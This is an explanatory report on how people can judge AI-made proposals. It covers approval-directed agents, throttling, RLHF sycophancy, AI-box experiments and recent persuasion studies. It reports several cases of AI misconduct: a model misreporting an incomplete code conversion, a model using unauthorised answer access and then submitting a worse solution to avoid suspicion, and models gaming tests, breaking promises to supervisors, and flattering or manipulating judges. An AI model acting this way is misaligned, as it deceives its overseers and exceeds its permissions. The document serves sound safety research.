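# Using AI to Help Judge AI Proposals, and Limiting an AI's Ability to Prevent Manipulation

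## Why is it hard to judge a proposal made by an AI?

AI systems now produce a lot of work that people have to accept or reject, including software, engineering designs, business plans and scientific research. In this report, a proposal is a piece of such work, the proposer is the AI system that makes it, and the judge is the person or group who decides whether to accept it. Sometimes a test can settle whether a proposal is good. When no test can, judging tends to get harder as the capability gap grows, meaning how much more able the proposer is than the judge at the task. A judge who could not have done the work may have little to go on except how good it looks, and developers commonly train AI systems in ways that reward looking good. The two broad answers in AI safety research are to limit the proposer's ability and to give the judge AI systems that help with the decision.

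### An employer with cleverer staff

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), illustrates the problem with a management example in his Arbital essay *Adversarial collaboration*. He imagines that he has hired people much smarter than he is. For some jobs, this causes no trouble. If he wants a good layout for the components on a chip, he can collect layouts from his staff, test each one and pay according to the results. He doesn't need to understand how anyone came up with the winning design, because the test measures what he wants.

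Then he asks the same staff to design an AI that will be smarter than any of them and will act on its own in the world. He wants it to share his values, but the staff might build one that shares theirs. He can build whatever they propose and test it in many environments, but the tests won't show him whose values it has. An AI with the staff's values would want the staff to collect their reward, so it would behave as if it had the employer's values for as long as he was watching. Waiting to see how things turn out would not help him before it was too late.

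The employer could choose to reward only proposals that he understands and that seem clearly good to him. This has some merit, since people often recognise good ideas that they could not have had themselves. But it gives the staff a reason to focus on convincing him, and Christiano worries that most compelling ideas are not actually good, especially when the ideas are complicated and their flaws subtle. Being extremely strict might protect the employer, but it might also take more effort than thinking of the idea himself.

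Refusing every proposal the judge cannot follow also has a downside. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Christiano described an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with "an inscrutable argument about physics". The judge can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

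On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that comparing an AI to a bad employee is "not that bad", and that the main difference is scale. If machines do nearly all the important thinking, he said, it is as if every human worked alongside ten bad employees. Another difference is where the bad motives come from. Employees arrive with their own values, whereas developers shape an AI's behaviour through training, and much of that training consists of somebody judging its outputs. Accepting a bad proposal can therefore do harm directly and also teach the AI to make more proposals like it.

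### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communication, honest or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They describe rational persuasion as supplying facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeding only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids or weakens that scrutiny, for instance by playing on a known bias or misrepresenting information. They treat deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026), where the work was done, gives the example of two AI models advising on a healthcare decision, in which one gives the person facts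 and the other uses fear to press them into an ill-informed choice.

Manipulation differs from rational persuasion in its method. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome, so a proposer that frightens a judge into accepting a sound design has still manipulated the judge. A judge can also accept a terrible design without being manipulated, if the proposer's explanation is honest and careful but wrong. A judge still has good reason to stay open to rational persuasion, since a proposer that explains its work well is more useful than one that cannot.

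Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as *deliberately* undermining a person's reasoning, but it is often unclear whether an AI does anything deliberately. An AI proposer could produce arguments that exploit a judge's blind spots simply because training favoured such arguments. The broader sense of manipulation, which depends on how the persuasion works and not on intent, covers that case as well.

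### How a bad proposal wins acceptance

The simplest way for a bad proposal to win approval is through an honest mistake that nobody notices. This happens constantly with human work, even without unusual pressure, and is most likely when the judge has no clear standard to apply. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such work "fuzzy". They count much of alignment research as an example, because it lacks clear criteria for success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Systematic flaws are worse than random ones because a second reviewer with the same blind spot adds little. Bowkis and colleagues add that even correct pieces of research can mislead if people combine them into an overall safety assessment that is more confident than the pieces warrant.

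Selecting proposals for how good they look makes an AI's work harder to judge. When a judge keeps the best-looking of many proposals, or a developer trains a model on many such judgements, this removes the faults the judge can see and leaves the rest. For this reason, Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers tend to miss, even if the AI is not scheming. Finding few errors in such work is therefore weaker evidence of its quality than finding few errors in a human colleague's work.

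Ryan Greenblatt gives an example of this in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a spring 2026 Redwood Research essay about his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer Anthropic models have since replaced. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other things while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, and it did none of the planned testing. The existing tests passed because nothing they covered had changed. In its write-up, the model described keeping the old code as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the model said it had not.

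That last detail is evidence against deliberate lying. Greenblatt suspects the cause is a mix of habits that scored well in training, though he concedes that a lack of ability is hard to rule out in many of his examples. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the particular problems he saw would shrink greatly within a year. He was much less hopeful about tasks on which human experts disagree.

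Deliberate deception is different because the proposer acts on its estimate of what the judge believes and will notice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. A model had gained unauthorised access to the answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Asking such a proposer whether it has done the job properly may be useless.

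Selection and intent are not sharply distinct, and the main experiment by Højmark and colleagues shows how training can move a model from one to the other. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were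 40% and 24%.

These models were unfinished and the situation was artificial, and breaking a promise falls short of planning to mislead a judge. Still, the late version's behavior depended heavily on what it thought its grader wanted, and that dependence had grown during ordinary capability training.

### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano made the judge's role explicit in 2014 with a design he called an approval-directed agent. In this design, an AI named Arthur estimates how highly Hugh, a human overseer, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead picks whatever action best advances some goal, whether or not anyone would approve of it.

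One advantage of the design is that if Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless assistant, which is a much milder failure than an AI that pursues the wrong goal and hides the fact. Hugh also has less to work out. In *Abstract approval-direction*, a later essay on Arbital, Christiano gives the example of an AI that must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh has to judge which box is the better bet given what the AI knows, but he doesn't have to find out where the diamond is. To make that judgment, he needs to know everything the AI knows "and nothing more".

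The drawback is that the decisions are limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less capable, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them. In chess, he plays moves that Hugh thinks are good and passes over a brilliant move if Hugh would take it for a blunder. Making Arthur more capable improves his play only until he surpasses Hugh. After that, any further improvement has to come from Hugh.

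In that case Arthur's extra ability is only wasted, but it can also do harm. Hugh's rating of an action is the action's true worth plus Hugh's error, so a search for the highest rating will find actions that are very good and also actions that Hugh badly overrates. The wider the search, the more extreme the errors it can find. Christiano notes that a system trained on human ratings would optimise its actions so that "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment", and that some safety researchers regard this problem as fatal to the approach. He hoped to strengthen the overseer and the agent together, with existing AI systems helping the overseer to keep up, but he called it a big open question whether that would leave a person well enough informed.

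In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write test cases for a programming problem and then write code that passes them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, in which rewards from later steps also reinforce earlier ones, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, so its measured score was high even though its code was bad. Under their method, each step earned only its own immediate reward, which included an overseer's opinion of how useful the step would be. The measured score fell, but the code improved when checked against separate, better tests.

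Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent learning only from human foresight would probably never find a move like Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. The researchers also show formally that the agent keeps an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. Their method blocks schemes that unfold over several steps, but it doesn't stop a rater from being fooled by a single persuasive step.

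### The same pressure in today's training

Approval-directed agents were a thought experiment, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training language models, works in a similar way. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three things that this process can confuse: whether an answer is correct, whether a hurried human thinks it is correct, and whether the reward model predicts that the human will think so, which is what training acts on.

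*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how bias among raters affects sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken. In the idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A trait becomes more common if answers that have it average a higher e^(βr) than answers that don't. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim half the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point above correction. After training, the model agrees 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. The calculation doesn't assume that the model intends to flatter anyone. A slight preference among raters is enough to make agreement more common, provided that the model gave both kinds of answer before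 training.

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers and probably contributed to the model's sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it in advance liked it. That trial was unlikely to catch the fault, since its users judged the model in much the same way as the users whose ratings had helped train it.

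Experimental evidence that RLHF makes models better at misleading people is weaker than its reputation suggests. Wen and colleagues found that human approval of a model's answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training while correctness barely changed, and that evaluators accepted wrong answers far more often. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference's blog, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the study's code. They found that the training setup for the reading-comprehension task had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model did not see the stories at all. The model learned to give answers that sounded right because it could not learn to give correct ones. When they fixed these faults and used a newer base model, accuracy rose from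 49% to 72% in the one setup they re-ran, though they did not repeat the tests on human evaluators. They accept that the incentive to mislead is real, both in theory and in products that learn from user feedback. Their result suggests that the strength of that incentive depends on whether the model can do the task and whether the judge has the information needed to check it.

Both conditions involve the capability gap between the AI and its judge, which can be narrowed by limiting the AI or helping the judge. Christiano's essay on the employer mentions both options. The employer could hire people who are cleverer than he is, but only by as much as the job requires, so that they have less ingenuity to use on making their ideas look good. Christiano calls this throttling. The employer could also hire a second team to convince him that the first team's idea is bad, so that he misses fewer flaws.

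## Why might an AI held to human level be no better at manipulation than a person?

Companies already judge the work of consultants, contractors and job applicants, some of whom would gladly mislead them, and on the whole they manage. If an AI had only the abilities of such people, its proposals should be about as safe to judge as theirs. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Manipulating a judge is a problem to be solved: the proposer has to find something that will get this judge to accept a bad proposal.
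2. An AI of human level can solve only the problems that people can solve.
3. It can therefore manipulate a judge no better than people can.
4. Society already copes with human manipulators, so it can cope with this AI too.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, since early statements of the idea contain only parts of it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, published an imaginary debate about keeping an AI on sealed hardware. The speaker who opposes the plan concedes that it might work for "dumber-than-human AI". The closest early match, a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong called *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, questions why anyone would build a superintelligent AI and then struggle to restrain it, when an AI at or slightly above human level would do. A reader asked why plans that take less computing power to find should be any safer. The author replied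 that less powerful minds could have come up with them, and that humans aren't intelligent enough for anyone to worry about them taking over the world. The post does not apply this reasoning to manipulation, though it could easily be extended that way.

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) also proposes limiting an AI so that it better matches human ability, but it claims only that the AI would then not exceed people by several orders of magnitude. An AI could meet that standard and still be much better at manipulation than anyone alive.

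### The case for a limit

A limit on an AI's ability works regardless of what the AI wants. The employer in Christiano's example has no test that would reveal an AI's values, but such a test matters less if the AI is no better at misleading him than an ordinary employee.

Christiano's Arbital essay *In defense of maximization* gives some support to this idea. It discusses the danger that approval-directed agents will exploit their overseer's errors. One of his answers is to apply the overseer's approval to the AI's internal steps of thought as well as its outward actions. That process has to end somewhere, and he suggests it may end in routines weaker than the overseer, for which this kind of exploitation is "a much smaller and more familiar concern". These routines are components inside an AI and weaker than the overseer, whereas a human-level proposer would be roughly the judge's equal.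 Similar reasoning still applies, because people have long experience of being misled by minds no stronger than their own.

Some evidence also suggests that people are hard to manipulate with human-level skill. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* that our ancestors probably faced strong selection both for manipulating others and for resisting manipulation, so few easy tricks should remain. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have very small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017. MKUltra, a CIA programme that looked for extreme methods of manipulation, had little success, although Barnes suspects it was poorly run. Most of this evidence concerns strangers trying to change people's politics, whereas a judge who has asked for a proposal and hopes to use it is more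 willing to listen.

Even people with a reason to deceive may do it badly. In Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, Christiano considers experts who are rewarded for convincing a layperson and don't care what is true. He notes that they might still follow the norms of civil discussion, or might not be very good at deception. He thinks developers could perhaps build AI systems that are also poor at deception, but that this would take extra work, because an AI that matched the experts' general ability would not automatically share this weakness.

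A judge can also take more time than the proposer did. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* relies on a weak agent being able to oversee a slightly smarter one by thinking for a long time. Overseeing a proposer who is only the judge's equal should be easier still.

### Throttling to fit the job

In Christiano's own version of throttling, from his Arbital essay, how clever the employer's staff may be depends on the job, not on a fixed human level. If the job is beyond any human, throttling permits a superhuman proposer, and nobody can then argue that it is no better at manipulation than a person. Christiano lists throttling among several additions to his main proposal and describes none of them as a silver bullet.

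The 2015 post starts with a human-level limit and ends with one closer to Christiano's. The obvious way to limit an AI is to give it slower processors and less memory, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "stunting". But the post concedes that nobody knows how much computing power is enough, or where dangerous superintelligence begins. It therefore proposes letting the AI work out the minimum it needs. An AI asked to plan how to collect 10,080 paperclips would aim to find, as quickly as possible, a plan with a 90% chance of working. It would have no reason to make itself cleverer than that required.

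The scheme in the post's main example still includes a very powerful system, a second AI with unlimited resources that estimates each plan's chance of success, although the author later calls that part optional. Another reader objected that the limited AI might find unsafe plans faster than safe ones. This matters a great deal when the test of a plan is a judge's approval, because an AI that minimises its effort will hand over a flawed design if making it look good takes less thought than making a good design.

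### Which human?

People differ enormously in how well they manipulate, so "human level" has to specify which people. An AI held to the level of an average adult would be reassuring but of little use in engineering or science. Jan Leike has proposed building a roughly human-level AI to do alignment research, and it would have to match experts. If the standard is the best human at each task, the AI could manipulate as well as the best con artists. Barnes treats what the most charismatic people could do, with plenty of time and information about their target, as a lower bound on what is possible in persuasion, and she expects that bound to be quite high.

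A developer would like an AI with an expert's skill at science and an average person's skill at manipulation. Limiting the AI's general ability doesn't guarantee this, because an AI's abilities are uneven. One reader of the 2015 post called human-level general AI a red herring because any such system would be better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) that evolution made people very skilled socially and less skilled at science, so an AI that matched their social skills would probably be much better than them at technical work. By the same reasoning, an AI that only matched scientists at science might be socially clumsy, which would favour a human-level limit. But language models could hold a fluent conversation well before they were much use in research. The limit therefore has to apply to manipulation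 itself, and a developer who wants to rely on it has to measure manipulation directly.

### The AI-box experiments

An AI that manipulates no better than a person may still be able to do serious harm, as Yudkowsky tried to show with a role-playing game called the AI-box experiment. One person plays an AI confined to a computer, and the other plays a gatekeeper who can release it. They exchange text messages for at least two hours, and the AI player wins by persuading the gatekeeper to release the AI.

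Yudkowsky, playing the AI, won the first two games, in March and July 2002. He had promised to pay the first gatekeeper $10 and the second $20 if they held out. Both had doubted that anything an AI said could persuade them. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three later games against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, partly because he didn't like the person he turned into when he began to lose.

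According to the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, another player, Justin Corwin, ran 26 trials with no time limit on people he had approached himself. He too secured his release in many of them, but not all. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes further victories, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* gives a defeated player's account.

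This is weak evidence about how often such persuasion works. Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers knew that no real AI would escape, and he has never released the transcripts, so nobody can check whether they gave in to an argument they would also have accepted if the AI had been real. The two losses came when release would have cost the gatekeeper a lot of money, which fits the idea that people resist harder when more is at stake. But Yudkowsky also thought that the later players, unlike the earlier ones, were mostly curious.

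The game is also an imperfect model of judging a proposal because some of its rules favour the AI player. The gatekeeper is alone, can't consult friends and has to keep talking. If the gatekeeper tests a supposed cure for cancer, the AI player decides what the test shows. A real judge could walk away, ask a colleague or run the test independently.

Another rule makes the AI player's task harder, because only a voluntary release counts. A gatekeeper who accepts a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device has not lost, even if a real AI could obviously use the device to escape. Accepting a harmful blueprint is exactly the mistake that a judge of proposals needs to avoid. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI could win if the gatekeeper accepted such a blueprint, and another with a committee of gatekeepers, but he left them for others to try. The games do show that a person, using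 only text, has sometimes talked someone out of a position they had firmly resolved to hold. An AI with the same skill could presumably do so too.

### Defences built for people

Society copes with human manipulators partly because people who deceive others tend to get a bad reputation. Reputation can also help protect people from a manipulative AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that people complied less with a model over repeated interactions once its unreliability became apparent. This should help judges who quickly learn whether advice was good, but a judge of alignment research may not find out for years, if ever.

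Copying can make reputation a weaker or a stronger check on an AI than on a person. A developer can withdraw a distrusted model and release a similar one under a new name, which is harder for a disgraced accountant to do. But catching one copy of a model cheating is strong evidence about every other copy, whereas catching one dishonest accountant is weak evidence about other accountants.

The law deters an AI less directly than it deters a person, who may fear a fine or prison. Courts can still hold a developer liable, which gives the developer a reason to prevent manipulation. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024) argues that AI-generated content should face stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another. One of his starting concerns is that language models could be used to manipulate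 people on an unprecedented scale.

Human manipulators are also short of time. Barnes thinks friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than strangers do, and that the main limit on persuasion is hours of personal contact. An AI can provide those hours to millions of people at once as a companion, tutor or assistant. She concludes that AI systems could have a very large effect on opinions without being superhumanly persuasive.

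Finally, people have learned to recognise how other people mislead them, and this knowledge may not carry over to AI. A buyer who knows how salesmen usually exaggerate may have little idea what to look for in a machine. Christiano suspects that how alien AI thinking is makes an AI's explanations harder to judge than a large gap in ability would.

### Speed, copies and search

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined a related safety proposal, an "oracle" AI that only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. In his own 2013 paper on oracles, which draws on the joint work, Armstrong explains why even a "human-comparable" mind would have great advantages if it ran on a computer.

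The most obvious advantage is speed. If an AI reasoned a thousand times faster than a person, it could research every reply thoroughly and choose its words carefully while appearing to answer at a normal pace. While a judge spent an hour reading a proposal, the AI would have the equivalent of 25 forty-hour weeks to prepare for the discussion.

Software can also be copied, so someone who trains an AI in a skill once can then make as many copies as they like. If a copy tires or loses motivation, its operator can replace it with one saved at its best moment, such as when it was doing especially well in a group conversation. Copies with different skills could form what Armstrong calls a super-committee. Human committees share information slowly and often work together badly. Armstrong argues that a committee of AIs would largely avoid these problems, so no human group could out-think it.

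None of this requires any copy of the AI to have an idea that a person could not have. A con artist who spends six months studying one wealthy victim needs only ordinary human abilities. Such efforts are rare because they are expensive, and an AI could make them cheap. The claim that society copes with human manipulators depends partly on how much manipulation costs.

Speed and copying also let an AI search through many attempts. Yudkowsky says that when people can't think of any argument that would convince them of something, their brains have run a search that hasn't found one yet. Suppose an attempt of ordinary human quality has a 2% chance of getting a bad proposal past a certain judge, and an AI drafts 100 such attempts. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If the AI can tell which draft will work and shows the judge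 only that one, it will succeed that often.

### Does the search need superhuman foresight?

The natural reply is that the AI's ability to tell which draft will work is beyond human level. A human fraudster could also write 100 drafts, but wouldn't succeed 87% of the time, because fraudsters can't tell which draft will fool a particular judge. An AI that chose at random would still succeed only 2% of the time. An AI that always chose correctly would be predicting people far better than people can, so its skill at manipulation would exceed human level.

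Between those extremes, the AI's accuracy matters much more than the number of drafts. Suppose the AI's test passes 80% of the drafts that would work and 10% of those that would not. Of 1,000 drafts, about 20 would work, and 16 of those would pass, along with about 98 of the other 980. A draft that passes has a 14% chance of working, which is seven times the original rate but well short of 87%. Writing another thousand drafts would not raise that chance. A second test of the same accuracy, with errors independent of the first, would raise it to about 57%. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so having a second copy check the drafts may add much less.

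The drafts may not be independent either. Perhaps 2% of judges would accept almost anything, and the rest check every claim against the evidence and would reject all 100 drafts. Searching would then not help the AI against a careful judge. Real judges are presumably somewhere in between, with weaknesses that would lead them to accept some drafts and checking habits that would lead them to reject many at once.

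If an AI can predict which draft will fool the judge, an AI of similar ability working for the judge should often be able to make the same prediction and warn the judge.

The reply works less well when the AI can make attempts on many different people. If 100 copies each make an ordinary attempt on a different judge, about two will succeed on average, and there is again an 87% chance of at least one success, without any copy having to predict anything. Senders of fraudulent email already use this approach. It is most dangerous when failed attempts have few consequences for the AI and a single acceptance is enough to cause serious harm. It is much less dangerous if the judges share information or if several of them must agree.

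The searching can also happen during training, before the AI meets the judge. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations with people hired at $20 an hour, each of which could show whether an attempt at persuasion had worked. No human manipulator gets that much practice. A model trained this way could learn what works without being able to explain why, just as RLHF can make a model flatter its users without planning to. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) indicates that language models can be persuasive without planning around theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes and wants. An AI may therefore be good at persuasion even if it does poorly on tests of how well it understands people.

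Training may already have found ways to manipulate people, using more trials than any person could make. An AI whose planning and reasoning are no better than a person's could then have habits of persuasion that no person would have discovered. This weakens the first step of the argument, which treats manipulation as a problem that the AI itself has to solve.

A human-level limit could still protect a judge if it applied to the whole system's ability to manipulate. After all of the AI's training, the developer would have to measure how often it gets bad proposals past similar judges when it has all the time, copies and drafts it would have in real use. If that rate were no higher than an ordinary person's, the AI would be about as dangerous to the judge as an ordinary person making the same number of attempts. A limit on general intelligence would not ensure this, because speed, copying and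 training can each make an AI better at manipulation without making it more intelligent.

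## Are AI systems already more persuasive than people?

AI systems are already more persuasive than people in text conversations about politics and charity. In experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, AI models changed people's opinions more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers did. Most of the change faded within months, and no participant had to decide on a plan that could do serious harm. Still, the results are a problem for throttling, because limiting an AI's general ability limits its power to manipulate only if persuasiveness closely tracks its other abilities, and the two seem to be loosely linked.

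### No single human level

AI systems have never had the same combination of abilities as people. A chess program can beat the world champion but be unable to do anything else. A person who can do a physicist's job can usually also follow a conversation, cook a meal and notice that a colleague is upset. These abilities tend to come together in people, so it is natural to speak of human ability as one level.

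*The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the dangers of AI, predicts that weak AIs will have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". It also notes that an AI may stay within the human range at any one skill only briefly. For example, within a year AI went from never having beaten the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the strongest. If persuasion followed the same pattern, a developer aiming for human level would have little margin for error.

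*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that an AI might have and says AIs may differ greatly in which they have. It adds that an AI that is good at AI research might use that ability to give itself social skills, so weakness at persuasion might not last.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites this prediction and is the study that tests it most directly. There is some reason to expect language models to become persuasive early, because they learn from enormous amounts of text that people wrote to one another, and developers then train many of them on people's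 ratings of their responses.

### From a tie to a clear lead

Early comparisons found little difference on average between the persuasiveness of language models and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants in total and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But results varied widely between studies, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the search for studies ended in May 2025.

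One of the seven studies became well known because it seemed to show that an AI gains a lot from having personal data about its target, but a later correction weakened that finding. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in short online debates, some against another person and some against GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received demographic facts about the participant. Among pairs in which one side was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 with these facts was the more persuasive side 64.4% of the time. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. In the corrected analysis, GPT-4 with personal data was not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without it (p = 0.07), though the groups were small enough that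 the study could have missed a real difference.

The experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* is closer to a judge's situation, because its questions had right answers and both sides had money at stake. Participants took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either a paid human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. On about half of the questions, the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer.

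People working alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did, about twice the drop. When Claude argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4%, compared with 78.0% for the human persuaders. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found no significant overall advantage over people, although DeepSeek was also better than they were at getting wrong answers accepted. This comparison was weaker because it reused the human persuaders from the first experiment.

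Claude's advantage was about 13 percentage points on the first question of the quiz and fell by about one point with each further question. Among participants who remained at least 80% sure of a correct answer while Claude argued against it, the rate of following Claude dropped afterward from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion during real election campaigns. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and the team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Although participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, the conversations shifted their support for the candidates more than video adverts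 typically do, and about a third of the shift remained more than a month later. The study had no human persuader for comparison, so it shows that AI can be more persuasive than an advert, which is a lower standard than being more persuasive than a canvasser.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then looked for people who could persuade better than AI models. Their experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in Britain. In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a government policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

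All the human persuaders except the ordinary participants could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten policies that everyone argued about. Even so, the AI models moved opinion by about 13 points on average, more than any of the human groups.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
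|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary paid participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

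The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They learned to make more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Across the first two experiments, the team found no person who reliably did better than the average AI.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3% of the bonus.

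Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered the policy questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither AI nor human fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

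The rules may have put the human persuaders at a slight disadvantage. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and humans could not type while waiting for a reply. Canvassers also normally work face to face, where a friendly manner may help more. All the persuaders were strangers to the participants, so the results are weak evidence about whether an AI could be more persuasive than a trusted friend or doctor. However, developers have since released models more capable than any of the six tested.

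### What makes a model persuasive?

If persuasiveness came mainly from the same things that make a model generally capable, limiting general ability would also limit persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. The study had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and varied each model's size, training and instructions, and what it knew about the person.

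Bigger models were more persuasive, as the case for throttling assumes, but the difference was small. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with an increase of about 1.6 points in its effect on opinion, compared with an average effect of 9.4 points. On this trend, if a developer went back to a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power for safety, persuasiveness would fall by only about 3 points, while the loss in ability at research or engineering would probably be severe.

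How developers train a model after this initial stage can make a bigger difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. That gap is larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The share of factual claims that were accurate was also 12.5 percentage points lower in the newer version.

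Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

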